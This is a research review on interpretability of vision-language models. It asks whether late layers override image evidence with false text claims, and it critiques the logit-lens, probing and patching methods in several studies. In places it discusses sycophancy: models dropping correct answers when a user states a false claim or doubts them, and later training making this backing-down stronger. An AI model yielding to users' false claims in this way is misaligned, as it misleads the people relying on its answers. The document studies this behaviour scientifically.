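Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a small vision network to count black shapes and found that information in it could be readable without affecting the answer. The 12-layer network takes its answer from the final state of a single summary token. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from that token with about 90% accuracy. But replacing the token's state with one from a picture with a different count changed the answer only in the final layers. Probes in the middle layers read the total count poorly from the tokens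 covering the shapes, yet moving one of those tokens' states from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information to the summary token in the middle layers, which would undo an early swap. The same could happen at the answer position of a vision-language model, because layers after the readout can retrieve the colour again from other tokens.

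### What would show that later layers use it

A lead for "red" at a middle layer stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so it has some effect on the final scores even if no later layer uses it. In the earlier example, the log ratio of "red" to "blue" was +1.10 at a middle layer and −2.48 at the end. If the hidden state triples in length between those points, the final normalisation shrinks the original lead to +0.37, so the later layers must have contributed −2.85.

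A researcher can find out what the later layers do with the lead by removing it and letting them run. If $d$ is the output direction for "red" minus the one for "blue", the edited state is

$$h' = h - \frac{d\cdot h}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

which puts the two words level. The final log ratio then depends on how the later layers respond to the missing lead.

| Final log ratio after the edit | What the later layers normally do with the lead |
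|---|---|
| About −2.85 | Ignore it |
| Clearly lower, such as −4 | Build on it |
| Clearly higher, such as −1.5 | Work against it |

The model outputs "blue" in every row, as it did before the edit, so an experiment that counts only changed replies would show no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends measuring the gap between two logits, because an all-or-nothing measure can miss a component whose contribution is too small to change the answer.

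Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that late layers work against the correct answer when text models count the letters in a word. Probes could read the correct count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, though less well from the answer position, while the models' own answers were close to chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the logit lens showed the wrong answer's lead over the correct one growing mainly in the last two layers. But this model answers "1" to almost everything, so a late rise in "1" would look the same whatever count the earlier layers had encoded. Patching gave only weak support. The clearest sign of suppression was a single late head that worsened the score by 10% to 15% when the researchers patched in its output from a correct run.

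An edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the information is unused, either. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the head that normally does a job. In one case, they compensated for about 70% of the loss. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for text tokens. Patching their states between runs with different pictures did not override the image, which fits the near-zero effect that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found. But when the researchers replaced the image with random noise and inserted the text tokens' states from a run with the real picture, the model recovered the correct answer. The text tokens held enough visual information to produce the answer, but the model relied on them fully only when the direct route from the image was gone.

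### Errors on yes/no questions

Genpei Zhang's *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) tests whether models use the correct answers that a lens finds in their middle layers. The questions come from POPE, for example "Is there a chair in the image?" Those about absent objects name things that often appear with the objects in the picture, which makes a wrong "yes" more likely. None of the prompts contains a false claim for the model to agree with. Zhang collected 200 errors from each of three models and applied the logit lens at the last text token.

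An error counted as "encoded" if the true answer ranked first in the whole vocabulary at any layer within a chosen range. The table gives the share of errors that were encoded and the share in which the model wrongly said "no".

| Model | Layers searched | True answer on top at some layer | Errors that were a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12–24 of 32 | 74.5% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10–21 of 28 | 91.0% | 79% |
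| InternVL3-8B | 6–26 of 28 | 68.5% | 42% |

The rates are high, but a lens that shows "yes" for every image could produce much of this result. It would be right whenever the model wrongly says "no", because the true answer is then "yes", and wrong on all the other errors. Its hit rate would therefore equal the share of errors that were a wrong "no".

Zhang describes almost exactly this pattern. When the model wrongly answered "no", the top word decoded from the middle layers was "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", the top word was the correct answer, "no", in fewer than 5%. Zhang takes this to mean that the two kinds of error differ inside the model, but the top word may simply be "yes" in both.

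For LLaVA, the numbers fit a constant "yes" almost perfectly. All 148 of its wrong "no" answers were hits, so the overall rate of 74.5% means that only one of its 52 wrong "yes" answers was a hit. The informal experiment on the same model supports this, since the preference for "yes" began to climb around layer 13 whether or not the object was present. Among the questions that LLaVA answered correctly, the true answer was in the top five words for 57.7% at layer 18 and 98.5% at layer 19. Half of POPE's questions have "yes" as the true answer, so 57.7% is also roughly what one would expect if "no" seldom became readable before layer 19.

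The paper's figures for the other two models, Qwen and InternVL3, conflict. If fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers were hits, the overall rate could be at most about 80% for Qwen and 47% for InternVL3, well below the reported 91.0% and 68.5%. The paper also breaks the errors down by type in two places, and both breakdowns give rates well above 5%. In one table, "no" reached the top in 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers and in 16 of InternVL3's 116. In the other breakdown, the counts are 24 of 42 and 56 of 111.

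Zhang attributes the differences between the tables to different layer ranges. That can't explain why InternVL3 has 84 wrong "no" answers in one table and 89 in the other, because that count doesn't depend on the lens. The first table also lists 24 errors without a hit for Qwen and 100 for InternVL3, which would cap the overall rates at 88% and 50%. The second table is at least compatible with the reported rates.

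On the second table's counts, a constant "yes" would account for 158 of Qwen's 182 hits and at most 89 of InternVL3's 137. The remaining 24 for Qwen and at least 48 for InternVL3 might be cases where the model formed the correct answer. They might also come from a lens that wavers between "yes" and "no", since one layer out of 12 or 21 is enough for a hit. Running the same search on correctly answered questions would help separate these explanations. If "yes" also tops some middle layer in most of the questions that the model rightly answers "no", a hit on an error is weak evidence that the model had formed the correct answer. Zhang used correctly answered questions to choose the layer ranges but doesn't report how often the false answer led in those layers.

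### A donor with the same wrong answer

Zhang then patched hidden states from other questions into the runs that had produced wrong answers, and hardly any answers became correct. Patching whole layers corrected 0 of 50 pairs for LLaVA, 0 of 44 for Qwen and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3 at any layer and position. Zhang concludes that the correct answer in the middle layers does not causally affect the output.

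The choice of donors makes this conclusion unsafe. A donor is the run that supplies the new state, and the receiver is the run that gets it. Zhang required that the donor's question have the opposite true answer to the receiver's, and that the model had answered it correctly. Requiring opposite answers was sensible because the state from a donor with the same true answer could carry that answer into the receiver, changing the reply without showing anything about the receiver's own middle layers.

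On yes/no questions, however, the rule can pair two runs that give the same answer. Suppose the receiver is a picture with a chair, and the model wrongly says there is no chair. The true answer is "yes", so the donor's true answer has to be "no". The donor might be a picture without a dog, for which the model correctly answers "no". Both runs then output "no", but the patch counts as a success only if the patched run outputs "yes".

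Suppose the final "yes" logit minus the "no" logit is −1 in the receiver and −3 in the donor. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patched run's output typically lies between those of the two original runs, so here it would typically still be "no". If the receiver's middle layers did contain a "yes" that affected the output, the patch would overwrite it and, if anything, lower the logit difference further. So one would expect almost no flips whether or not the model uses the encoded answer. In LLaVA, the donor's middle layers probably also show "yes", in which case the patch replaces one "yes" state with another.

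Zhang tested patches at the first token of the prompt, the last image token and the last text token. The first-token patches could not have changed anything. Because of the causal mask, that token's state is the same in every prompt that starts with it, so patching it replaces a vector with an exact copy.

The samples are also small. The upper 95% confidence limits on the flip rates are 7.1%, 8.0% and 10.6%, so even at face value the results don't rule out rates above the paper's 5% threshold.

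Zhang also patched single attention heads and reports no flips for Qwen in 12,600 runs. However, the numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs given for this sweep multiply to 100,800, and an appendix mentions one flip. Whichever figures are right, the donors had the same problem. In LLaVA, patching the best head corrected 1 of 32 answers.

### One head in InternVL3

However, patching the output of a single head in layer 20 of InternVL3 at the last text token corrected 13 of 50 answers. Zhang added several controls and repeated the test on 50 new pairs, which guards against having picked one head out of many that did well only by chance.

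| Patch | Answers corrected, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The head's output from the donor | 16 |
| Random noise of the same size in its place | 7 |
| Zeros in its place | 5 |
| A different head in layer 20 | 0 |
| The head with the same number in layer 19 | 3 |

The effect clearly depends on which head is patched, but the evidence that it depends on what the donor supplies is weaker, because the difference between 16 and 7 could be chance (p = 0.056). The donor had also given the same wrong answer as the receiver, so it is unlikely to have supplied the correct one. The patch more likely works by removing something the head was contributing to the error, which would explain why noise and zeros also help.

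The head doesn't seem to carry the encoded answer. "Yes" and "no" were never among the top five words when Zhang decoded its output, and 96% of its attention went to its own position and 0.3% to the image.

Zhang takes this head as proof that the method can detect causal heads when they exist. That is fair for patches of single heads, but the same head suggests that whole-layer patches can miss them. Patching the full state after layer 20 also replaces this head's output, yet such patches corrected at most one answer in 50, plausibly because the rest of the donor's state carried over the donor's "no".

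### A donor with the right answer

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) used the other kind of donor, and patching worked more often. Models judged statements about a picture as TRUE or FALSE, including plainly false ones such as "The couch is above the teddy bear". LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 78% of the false statements and Qwen-VL-Chat accepted 75%. This task is closer to the red car example than POPE is, because the prompt contains a claim that the image contradicts.

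Thube paired a false statement that LLaVA had accepted with one about the same picture that it had correctly rejected. Patching some activations from the second run into the first changed the verdict to FALSE in about 23% of 420 trials. Both experiments aimed to correct the receiving run, but only Thube's donor runs had already given the answer that counted as a success.

| Experiment | Receiver says | Donor says | Success means |
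|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, true answer "yes" | "no" | "no" | "yes" |
| Zhang, true answer "no" | "yes" | "yes" | "no" |
| Thube | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE |

The 23% therefore doesn't contradict Zhang's near-zero rates. It is open to the objection that Zhang's rule was meant to avoid, because the patch may have carried only the verdict FALSE from one run to the other, and nothing about couches and teddy bears.

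LLaVA's results give a particular reason to suspect this. When Thube reversed a statement, for example by changing "left" to "right", the model changed its verdict in only 1.2% of cases. A model that gives the same verdict on a statement and its reverse is hardly using the positions of the objects, so even its correct rejections may not be based on them. Patching the same donors into runs where TRUE is the correct verdict would test this. If those runs turned to FALSE just as often, the patch would be transferring a verdict rather than information about the image.

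Thube compared the patches with random donors and reports that the effects survived, but shows the comparison in detail only for CLIP, a model that matches images with text and doesn't write replies. It is also unclear where in LLaVA the effect occurs. The paper's text places it in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers", while a figure highlights layers 7 and 8. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers and no separate cross-attention, since its image tokens are in the same sequence as the text. If 7 and 8 are positions among those 32 layers, the effect is too early to be a late-layer override.

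*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* keeps the image and the question fixed. The researchers add heavy noise to the image tokens, restore one component at a time from the intact run, and measure the change in the logit gap between the correct and the incorrect answer. This shows which components carry visual information to the output, and the continuous measure picks up partial effects. But the donor run again has the right answer, and the receiving run goes wrong because the noise obscures the image, whereas in an override the image is intact.

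### Adding the middle layers back at the output

Zhang also tried to correct LLaVA's errors by adding the lens scores from layer 12 to the final scores:

$$z' = z_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{12})$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this corrected 128 of 149 wrong "no" answers and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers. With $\alpha = 2$, it corrected all 149 wrong "no" answers and still none of the wrong "yes" answers. Zhang regards this selective effect as evidence that the errors fall into real categories.

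Layer 12 would produce the same result if it favoured "yes" whatever the picture shows, because adding its scores could then turn "no" into "yes" but never the reverse. A fixed bonus for "yes" might have worked just as well, and Zhang didn't compare the two. Either method would also change some correct "no" answers to "yes". The figures cover only errors, and Zhang acknowledges that applying one correction to the whole benchmark does not raise accuracy.

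The method used for the other two models, Qwen and InternVL3, has a similar effect. Adding an instruction that ends "when in doubt, say yes" corrected 31 of Qwen's 158 wrong "no" answers and 19 of InternVL3's 89. It corrected none of Qwen's wrong "yes" answers and two of InternVL3's 111. Any push towards "yes" should correct some wrong "no" answers but not wrong "yes" answers.

Blending is better evidence that a middle layer holds the correct answer when questions have many possible answers. A constant "yes" can't explain why CALRD, the correction by Li, Cheng and colleagues, helped with open-ended questions. But blending still doesn't show that the model was using that answer, because it adds the scores after the last layer.

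Amplifying a component far beyond its normal strength raises a similar difficulty. When Hua and colleagues multiplied one head's output by ten, Qwen2.5-VL more often reported what the image showed. The head can evidently promote the image's answer, but this experiment doesn't show how much it contributes at its normal strength. Switching the head off would be a better test of that.

### An experiment for false claims

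An experiment that could settle whether the decoded answer affects the output needs at least three possible answers, so that the donor and receiver runs can have different image-correct answers but give the same reply. For example, researchers could show the model a red car in one run and an otherwise identical green car in another, following each image with "The car is blue. What colour is the car?" They would keep only the pairs for which the model names both colours correctly without the claim and says "blue" to both with it. They would use half of these pairs to choose a layer where the lens ranks the image colour above "blue", and the other half for the test.

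The first test copies the answer position's state at that layer from the green-car run into the red-car run. Both runs end in "blue", so the patched run probably will too, but the final logits for "green" and "red" can still move. The copied state's lead for "green" over "red" would shift them slightly even if no later layer used it, because the residual stream carries it to the output. If "green" gains much more on "red" than that, the later layers are using the colour information at the answer position.

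The next step is to look for attention heads above the chosen layer whose removal makes the model say "red". Lietzow and colleagues did the equivalent for stored knowledge and found that removing a few heads, mostly in late layers, switched most answers to the image colour. They selected heads by their effect on the output, which is a better guide here than the lens because most of the heads they found hardly ever wrote a colour word directly into the hidden state. A search for colour words would have missed those heads.

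If the model outputs "red" when these heads are removed, the middle layer may already have encoded "red", or the later layers may have read it from the picture once the push towards "blue" was gone. Removing the heads and copying in the green-car state at the same time would distinguish these explanations. If the model then outputs "green", the middle-layer state determines the answer that the late heads normally displace, and the override view is right for these items. If it still outputs "red", the later layers got the colour from somewhere else, and the lead found with the lens was not the source of the answer.

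There may be no late heads whose removal restores "red". Removing heads below the chosen layer might restore it instead, as patching four early heads did for most stated opinions in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. That result would support the view that the claim acts before an answer forms, particularly if the lens also shows "red" leading at any layer in only a few items.

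Experiments that remove attention heads always need a comparison with removing random heads from the same layers, like the one in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. Removing heads can also change more than whether the model agrees with the false claim. In that study, removing the ten selected heads from Janus-Pro cut the share of replies that wrote the number as a digit, as the prompt had, from 44% to 3%. These heads evidently help copy the number's form as well as its value.

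For the car, a useful test would therefore be to remove the late heads and ask the model "What colour did I say the car was?" If it can no longer answer "blue", the heads were supplying the claim to the answer position in general. If it still answers "blue", they matter specifically when the model has to choose between the claim and the picture.

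## How consistent the pattern is across model families

Even a decisive result on one model would apply only to that model. The table lists the layer-by-layer results so far. "By selection" means the researchers looked only at runs that ended in the wrong answer, so any lead for the correct answer was bound to disappear.

| Model | Layers | Conflict | Readout | Relative depth at which the image-correct answer leads | Later lost? | Study |
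|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32 | False passage | Logit lens | Early and middle layers, on average | Yes, by selection | Li, Cheng and colleagues |
| InstructBLIP-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B | 28–36 | False passage | Gains from CALRD only | Not reported | Not reported | Li, Cheng and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32 | Coloured shape with false text | Logit lens | No lead where the text was clearly easier | Nothing to lose | Zhang, Wang and colleagues |
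| Hulu-Med 4B | 36 | False sentence about a medical image | Tuned lens | From the first layers to 0.50–0.69 | Yes, by selection | Zhu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | User rejects the correct answer and names a wrong one | Probe for giving in | Not measured | Not measured | Li, Ji and colleagues |
| Recent models such as Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | User states a false claim | None | Not measured | Not measured | None of these studies |
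| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 36 | Edited count against stored knowledge | Probes | Differs by item | In 49.8% of errors | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | Edited count against stored knowledge | Probes | Differs by item | In 62.5% of errors | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | Visual illusion | Logit lens | 0.55–0.70 | Yes, for one picture | Watanabe and colleagues |
| Ten models | 28–80 | Altered colour against stored knowledge | Logit lens | From 0.36–0.71 onwards | Usually not | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues |
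| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | Invented object in a caption | Logit lens | 0.63–0.88 | Yes, by selection | Wang, Chen and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B | 32, 28, 28 | Errors on yes/no questions, no claim | Logit lens | Strongest near 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 | Yes, by selection | Genpei Zhang |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | Wrong options longer than the correct one | Logit lens | No lead in errors, on average | Nothing to lose | Atabuzzaman and colleagues |

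Only LLaVA-1.6-7B and Hulu-Med 4B have a curve in which the image-correct answer leads and then loses to a false text. LLaVA-1.6-7B also has a table row that shows no such lead.

None of these studies tracked the image-correct answer through the layers of a recent vision-language model when a user stated a false opinion. Li, Ji and colleagues came closest, but they used an older model and did not read out the correct answer.

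### Why depths are hard to compare

Comparing models by relative depth is fair only if each step of the computation takes up the same fraction of the layers in every model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Same Attention, Different Truths*. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and measured its attention to the image at each layer for each word it wrote. For words that name objects, attention to the image was highest in layers 20 to 27. The paper's supplement gives the corresponding layers for three more models.

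| Model | Layers | Highest attention to the image | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 20–27 | 0.63–0.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 22–29 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Shikra-7B | 32 | 19–29 | 0.59–0.91 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 15–28 | 0.54–1.00 |

This stage is eight layers long in both LLaVA-1.5 models, and its starting points are only two layers apart. Most of the 13B model's extra layers come after it. A relative depth of 0.75 therefore falls in the middle of the stage in the 7B model and just after it in the 13B model. In Qwen2-VL, attention to the image stays high up to the last layer, while in LLaVA attention shifts back to the text in the final layers, so "late layers" may not mean the same thing in the two families.

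Models with the same name can also contain different language models. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) studied a LLaVA-1.6-7B built on Vicuna, whereas Zhou and colleagues used one built on Mistral. This could explain some of the conflicting results for LLaVA-1.6. Results can also differ between models that share a language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-7B both build on Qwen2 and have 28 layers, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the image colour overtook the stored colour at a relative depth of 0.60 in one and 0.71 in the other.

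All the models in the first table place image tokens in the same sequence as the text. Some others, such as Flamingo and Llama 3.2 Vision, have cross-attention layers inserted at intervals, in which the text tokens draw directly on the image encoder's output. The language model in these systems has no image tokens for a lens to decode, and "red" can reach the answer position only after the text has passed through one of the cross-attention layers. The depth at which it appears would therefore depend partly on where the developers put those layers. Wu and colleagues name such models as an important next test. Llama 3.2 11B agreed with some of the false hints in *PENDULUM*, so it has failures to study.

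The choice of readout can matter as much as the choice of model. Genpei Zhang and Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, both applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B on the harder questions in POPE. Zhang found the true answer on top most often around layers 12 and 13. Mann and colleagues found almost nothing up to layer 16, and a lead only from about layer 21. They measured it as a "truth margin", the logit of the correct answer $y^*$ minus that of its best competitor:

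$$\Delta M_\ell = z_\ell(y^*) - \max_{y\neq y^*} z_\ell(y)$$

A constant preference for "yes" could account for Zhang's hits, and it would also explain the disagreement. Mann and colleagues averaged over the benchmark, where half the true answers are "yes". The preference would raise the margin on one half of the questions and lower it on the other half, so its effects would largely cancel out in the average.

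Even at the last layer, the measured answer depends on which tokens the researcher counts. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) compares two rules for deciding whether LLaVA-1.5-7B has said "yes" or "no", one using eight tokens and the other two. Switching to two tokens changed between 40% and 56% of the "no" answers to "yes", depending on the set of questions, and never changed a "yes" to a "no". On the hardest set, the same model's accuracy fell from 83% to 70%. The readout method also affects results for image tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) tested six off-the-shelf models, and in all of them its own method found more interpretable content in the image tokens than the logit lens did. If a study finds no "red" at some layer, the cause may therefore be its readout method.

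### Three model families on the same questions

Mann and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing three models with the same procedure, though none of their prompts contained a false claim. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the average truth margin was largest at the last layer. In PaliGemma-3B, it peaked at layer 14 of 18 and then partly declined.

If the correct answer loses some of its lead in PaliGemma's last layers even without a false claim, a similar decline with one would be weak evidence for the override view, because the claim may not have caused it. The same decline would be more surprising in the other two models. Researchers therefore can't use one family's baseline to interpret another's results.

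One PaliGemma example does look like an override. The model answered "no" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, but the correct answer was "yes". The lens showed "yes" rising through layers 0 to 10 before "no" overtook it at layer 14. However, this is only one image, and a general early preference for "yes" would produce the same curve.

Mann and colleagues also conclude that LLaVA depends on a fragile set of late neurons while the other two models spread the information widely. Removing five selected neurons from LLaVA's layer 31 lowered its accuracy by 2.0 points on 200 questions, a net loss of four answers, while removing five random ones had no effect. Qwen2-VL lost no accuracy when they removed more than half the neurons in layer 25, but it had scored only 55% before the removal, which is close to chance if these were yes/no questions. The PaliGemma result is more convincing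 because the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 96% when they removed about half the neurons in one layer. The evidence that the families differ in robustness is therefore weak, though their margin curves clearly differ.

### When information moves from the image to the text

Wu and colleagues asked where the information about the answer is at each layer, without decoding any particular word. They averaged the hidden states of all image tokens into one vector, $X_V$, and those of all question tokens into another, $X_L$. They then estimated how much the two vectors reveal about the answer $Y$ and split the total into four parts:

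$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$R$ is the information that both vectors contain, $U_V$ is the information found only in the image tokens, $U_L$ is the information found only in the question tokens, and $S$ is the information available only from the two together. For the red car, $U_V$ would be high if the image tokens revealed "red" and the question tokens did not.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, on six kinds of ordinary question about photographs, $U_V$ was highest in the first layers and then fell. $U_L$ began to rise sharply around layer 19 of 32, a relative depth of 0.59, and made up about 82% of the total at the end. The pattern repeated in LLaVA-1.6-7B, the only other model tested, where the rise began around layer 18 and the final share was about 81%. The average correlations between the two models' curves ranged from 0.93 to 0.98 across the four parts. But both models have the same image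 encoder, the same number of layers and a Vicuna language model, so these results show only that the pattern repeats within one model family.

Wu and colleagues think the surge occurs because the question tokens take up what the image shows, so that "red" counts as language information once it has moved into them. That fits the route that attention knockout revealed in other LLaVA experiments, and it would be a normal step towards a correct answer rather than a sign of the text overriding the image.

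In a knockout experiment, however, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question tokens to the image tokens in every layer of LLaVA-1.6. If $U_L$ consisted mainly of visual information, it should have dropped sharply. Instead, it rose by 4% to 10% in three of the six tasks and fell by no more than about 3% in the others. Wu and colleagues think the model compensated for the blocked attention, but the result could also mean that $U_L$ mostly measures something other than visual information.

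The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. A single word from LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits, but the totals at the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 exceed that in five of the six tasks and reach 32 bits in one. This limit applies if $Y$ is a discrete answer, as the main text defines it, but not if $Y$ is a continuous logit, as the appendix describes it. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute values. The timing of the surge may be more reliable, but the prompts contain no false claim, so it can't show whether an image-correct answer formed and was then lost.

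In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues examined the image tokens more directly, applying the logit lens to those that received the most attention as the model named an object. These tokens decoded to matching word pieces when the object was real, such as a suitcase, but not when the model had invented it. The supplement shows examples of this contrast in LLaVA-1.5, Shikra and Qwen2-VL. The contrast is partly expected, because no part of the picture shows the invented object.

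The researchers then hid the image regions that had drawn the most attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this removed about two thirds of the invented objects. The rest persisted while attention moved elsewhere, often to regions that decoded correctly. In one case, the model wrote "microwave" while attending to a region that decoded as "vent". The image tokens held accurate information that the output didn't reflect, but "vent" may never have been the model's candidate for the next word.

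### Size, generation and training stage

Larger models aren't consistently better at resisting misleading expectations. *CounterCount* (2026) tests 16 models on pictures in which the number of some familiar feature has been changed. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Larger models did better within most open families, but worse within Gemma-3. *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (2026) uses software diagrams that contradict a model's expectations. On one set, larger versions of Qwen3 did better, while larger versions of InternVL3.5 did worse.

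These scores measure only outputs, so they don't show whether a model's size changes how it reaches the answer. The lens results are just as mixed. In the ten-model study, the image colour overtook the stored colour earlier in the larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but later in the larger LLaVA-1.5. Zhou and colleagues found that changes in their probe readings became tied to changes in the model's output from a relative depth of 0.71 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.59 in the 7B version and 0.77 in LLaVA-1.6. Neither experiment involved a false claim.

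Comparing Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Qwen3-VL-8B comes closer to isolating the effect of model generation, since the two are similar in size. False passages hurt both about equally on Conflict-VQA, but CALRD recovered less in Qwen3-VL-8B. The gap remained when Li, Cheng and colleagues changed how the models chose words. With beam search, which compares several possible replies, CALRD's gains were 4.8 points in the older model and 3.4 in the newer one. With random sampling from the most probable words, they were 7.4 and 3.2. The two generations differ in both architecture and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to a single change.

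Training stage is easier to isolate in text models, because some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such copies from five lines of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The earliest copies, called base models, had been trained only to predict text. The later ones had also been trained on example replies, and some on people's preferences between replies.

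A count of changed answers mixes two things: how strongly the claim affects a model and how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separate them. They first measure the lead of the model's own answer over the claimed one without the claim, as a difference in log-probability, and then again with the claim:

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{without claim}} - \text{gap}_{\text{with claim}}$$

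Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 3 in one model and by 5 in another, and the user's false claim shifts the gap by 4 towards "blue" in both. The first model now favours "blue" by 1 and agrees with the user, while the second still favours "red" by 1, even though the claim affected both equally.

Every base model was already influenced by a claim placed before the question, more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Later training changed the size of these effects and made the models hold their answers more firmly. But the tendency to back down in conversation came from later training. When the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models largely kept their answers, but every later version abandoned its answer more often than its base model did. If the user also named an alternative, most of the later models gave up firm answers almost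 as readily as weak ones.

This supports the earlier distinction between stating a false claim and expressing doubt. It also suggests that a vision-language model could inherit its response to claims from a language model trained only on text. But Yao and colleagues read only the final logits of text models, and vision-language models are trained further on images. Their measure subtracts the log ratio of "red" to "blue" with the claim from the log ratio without it. Computing it at every layer would show where the claim starts to take effect, and would remove any preference for "red" that the lens shows in both runs. Researchers could then compare models that start with very different leads.

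### When sound contradicts a video

If late layers generally override evidence from other senses, they might do something similar with sound. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) gave VideoLLaMA2-7B mismatched clips, such as a barking dog with the sound of an engine, and asked whether the sound matched the picture.

Under the logit lens, the top word stopped changing after about layer 25.5, give or take one, in the original model and in three versions fine-tuned to align sound and video better. The fine-tuning changed how often the model said "yes" or "no", but not the layer where the top word settled. If the model has 28 layers, as the layer numbering suggests, layer 25.5 is at a relative depth of 0.91.

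An answer that settles late hasn't necessarily overridden an earlier one. The answer tracked in the study had no significant probability before layer 18, and the study doesn't report whether the correct answer led between layers 18 and 25. The study did find 21 attention heads in layers 15 to 18 whose removal made the model fail more often, and infers that the model detects the mismatch before later layers override it. But the heads were tested on 100 clips, and any change of at least one percentage point counted, so a change on a single clip was enough to qualify a head. The study acknowledges that the link between these heads and the late answer is only correlational.

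Another limitation is that the correct answer was "no" for 92% of the clips, so a model biased toward "yes" would fail on nearly all of them whether or not it had detected the mismatch. The study therefore shows late commitment in one model that also processes sound, which is compatible with an override but doesn't establish one.

### Closed models

All these readouts need access to hidden states, so the published evidence covers only open models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they studied stored knowledge, not false claims. The strongest closed models have not been tested this way, and it would be risky to assume that they work like LLaVA-1.6-7B when even Qwen2-VL-7B uses the image at a different point.

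Outside researchers can still measure how often closed models fail. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to pictures of places. When asked which country a picture showed, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 56.8%. When asked directly whether the text fitted the scene, they detected the conflict in only 35.2% and 13.9% of the altered pictures, respectively. These rates don't show whether the models first identified the right country and then discarded it, or never identified it.
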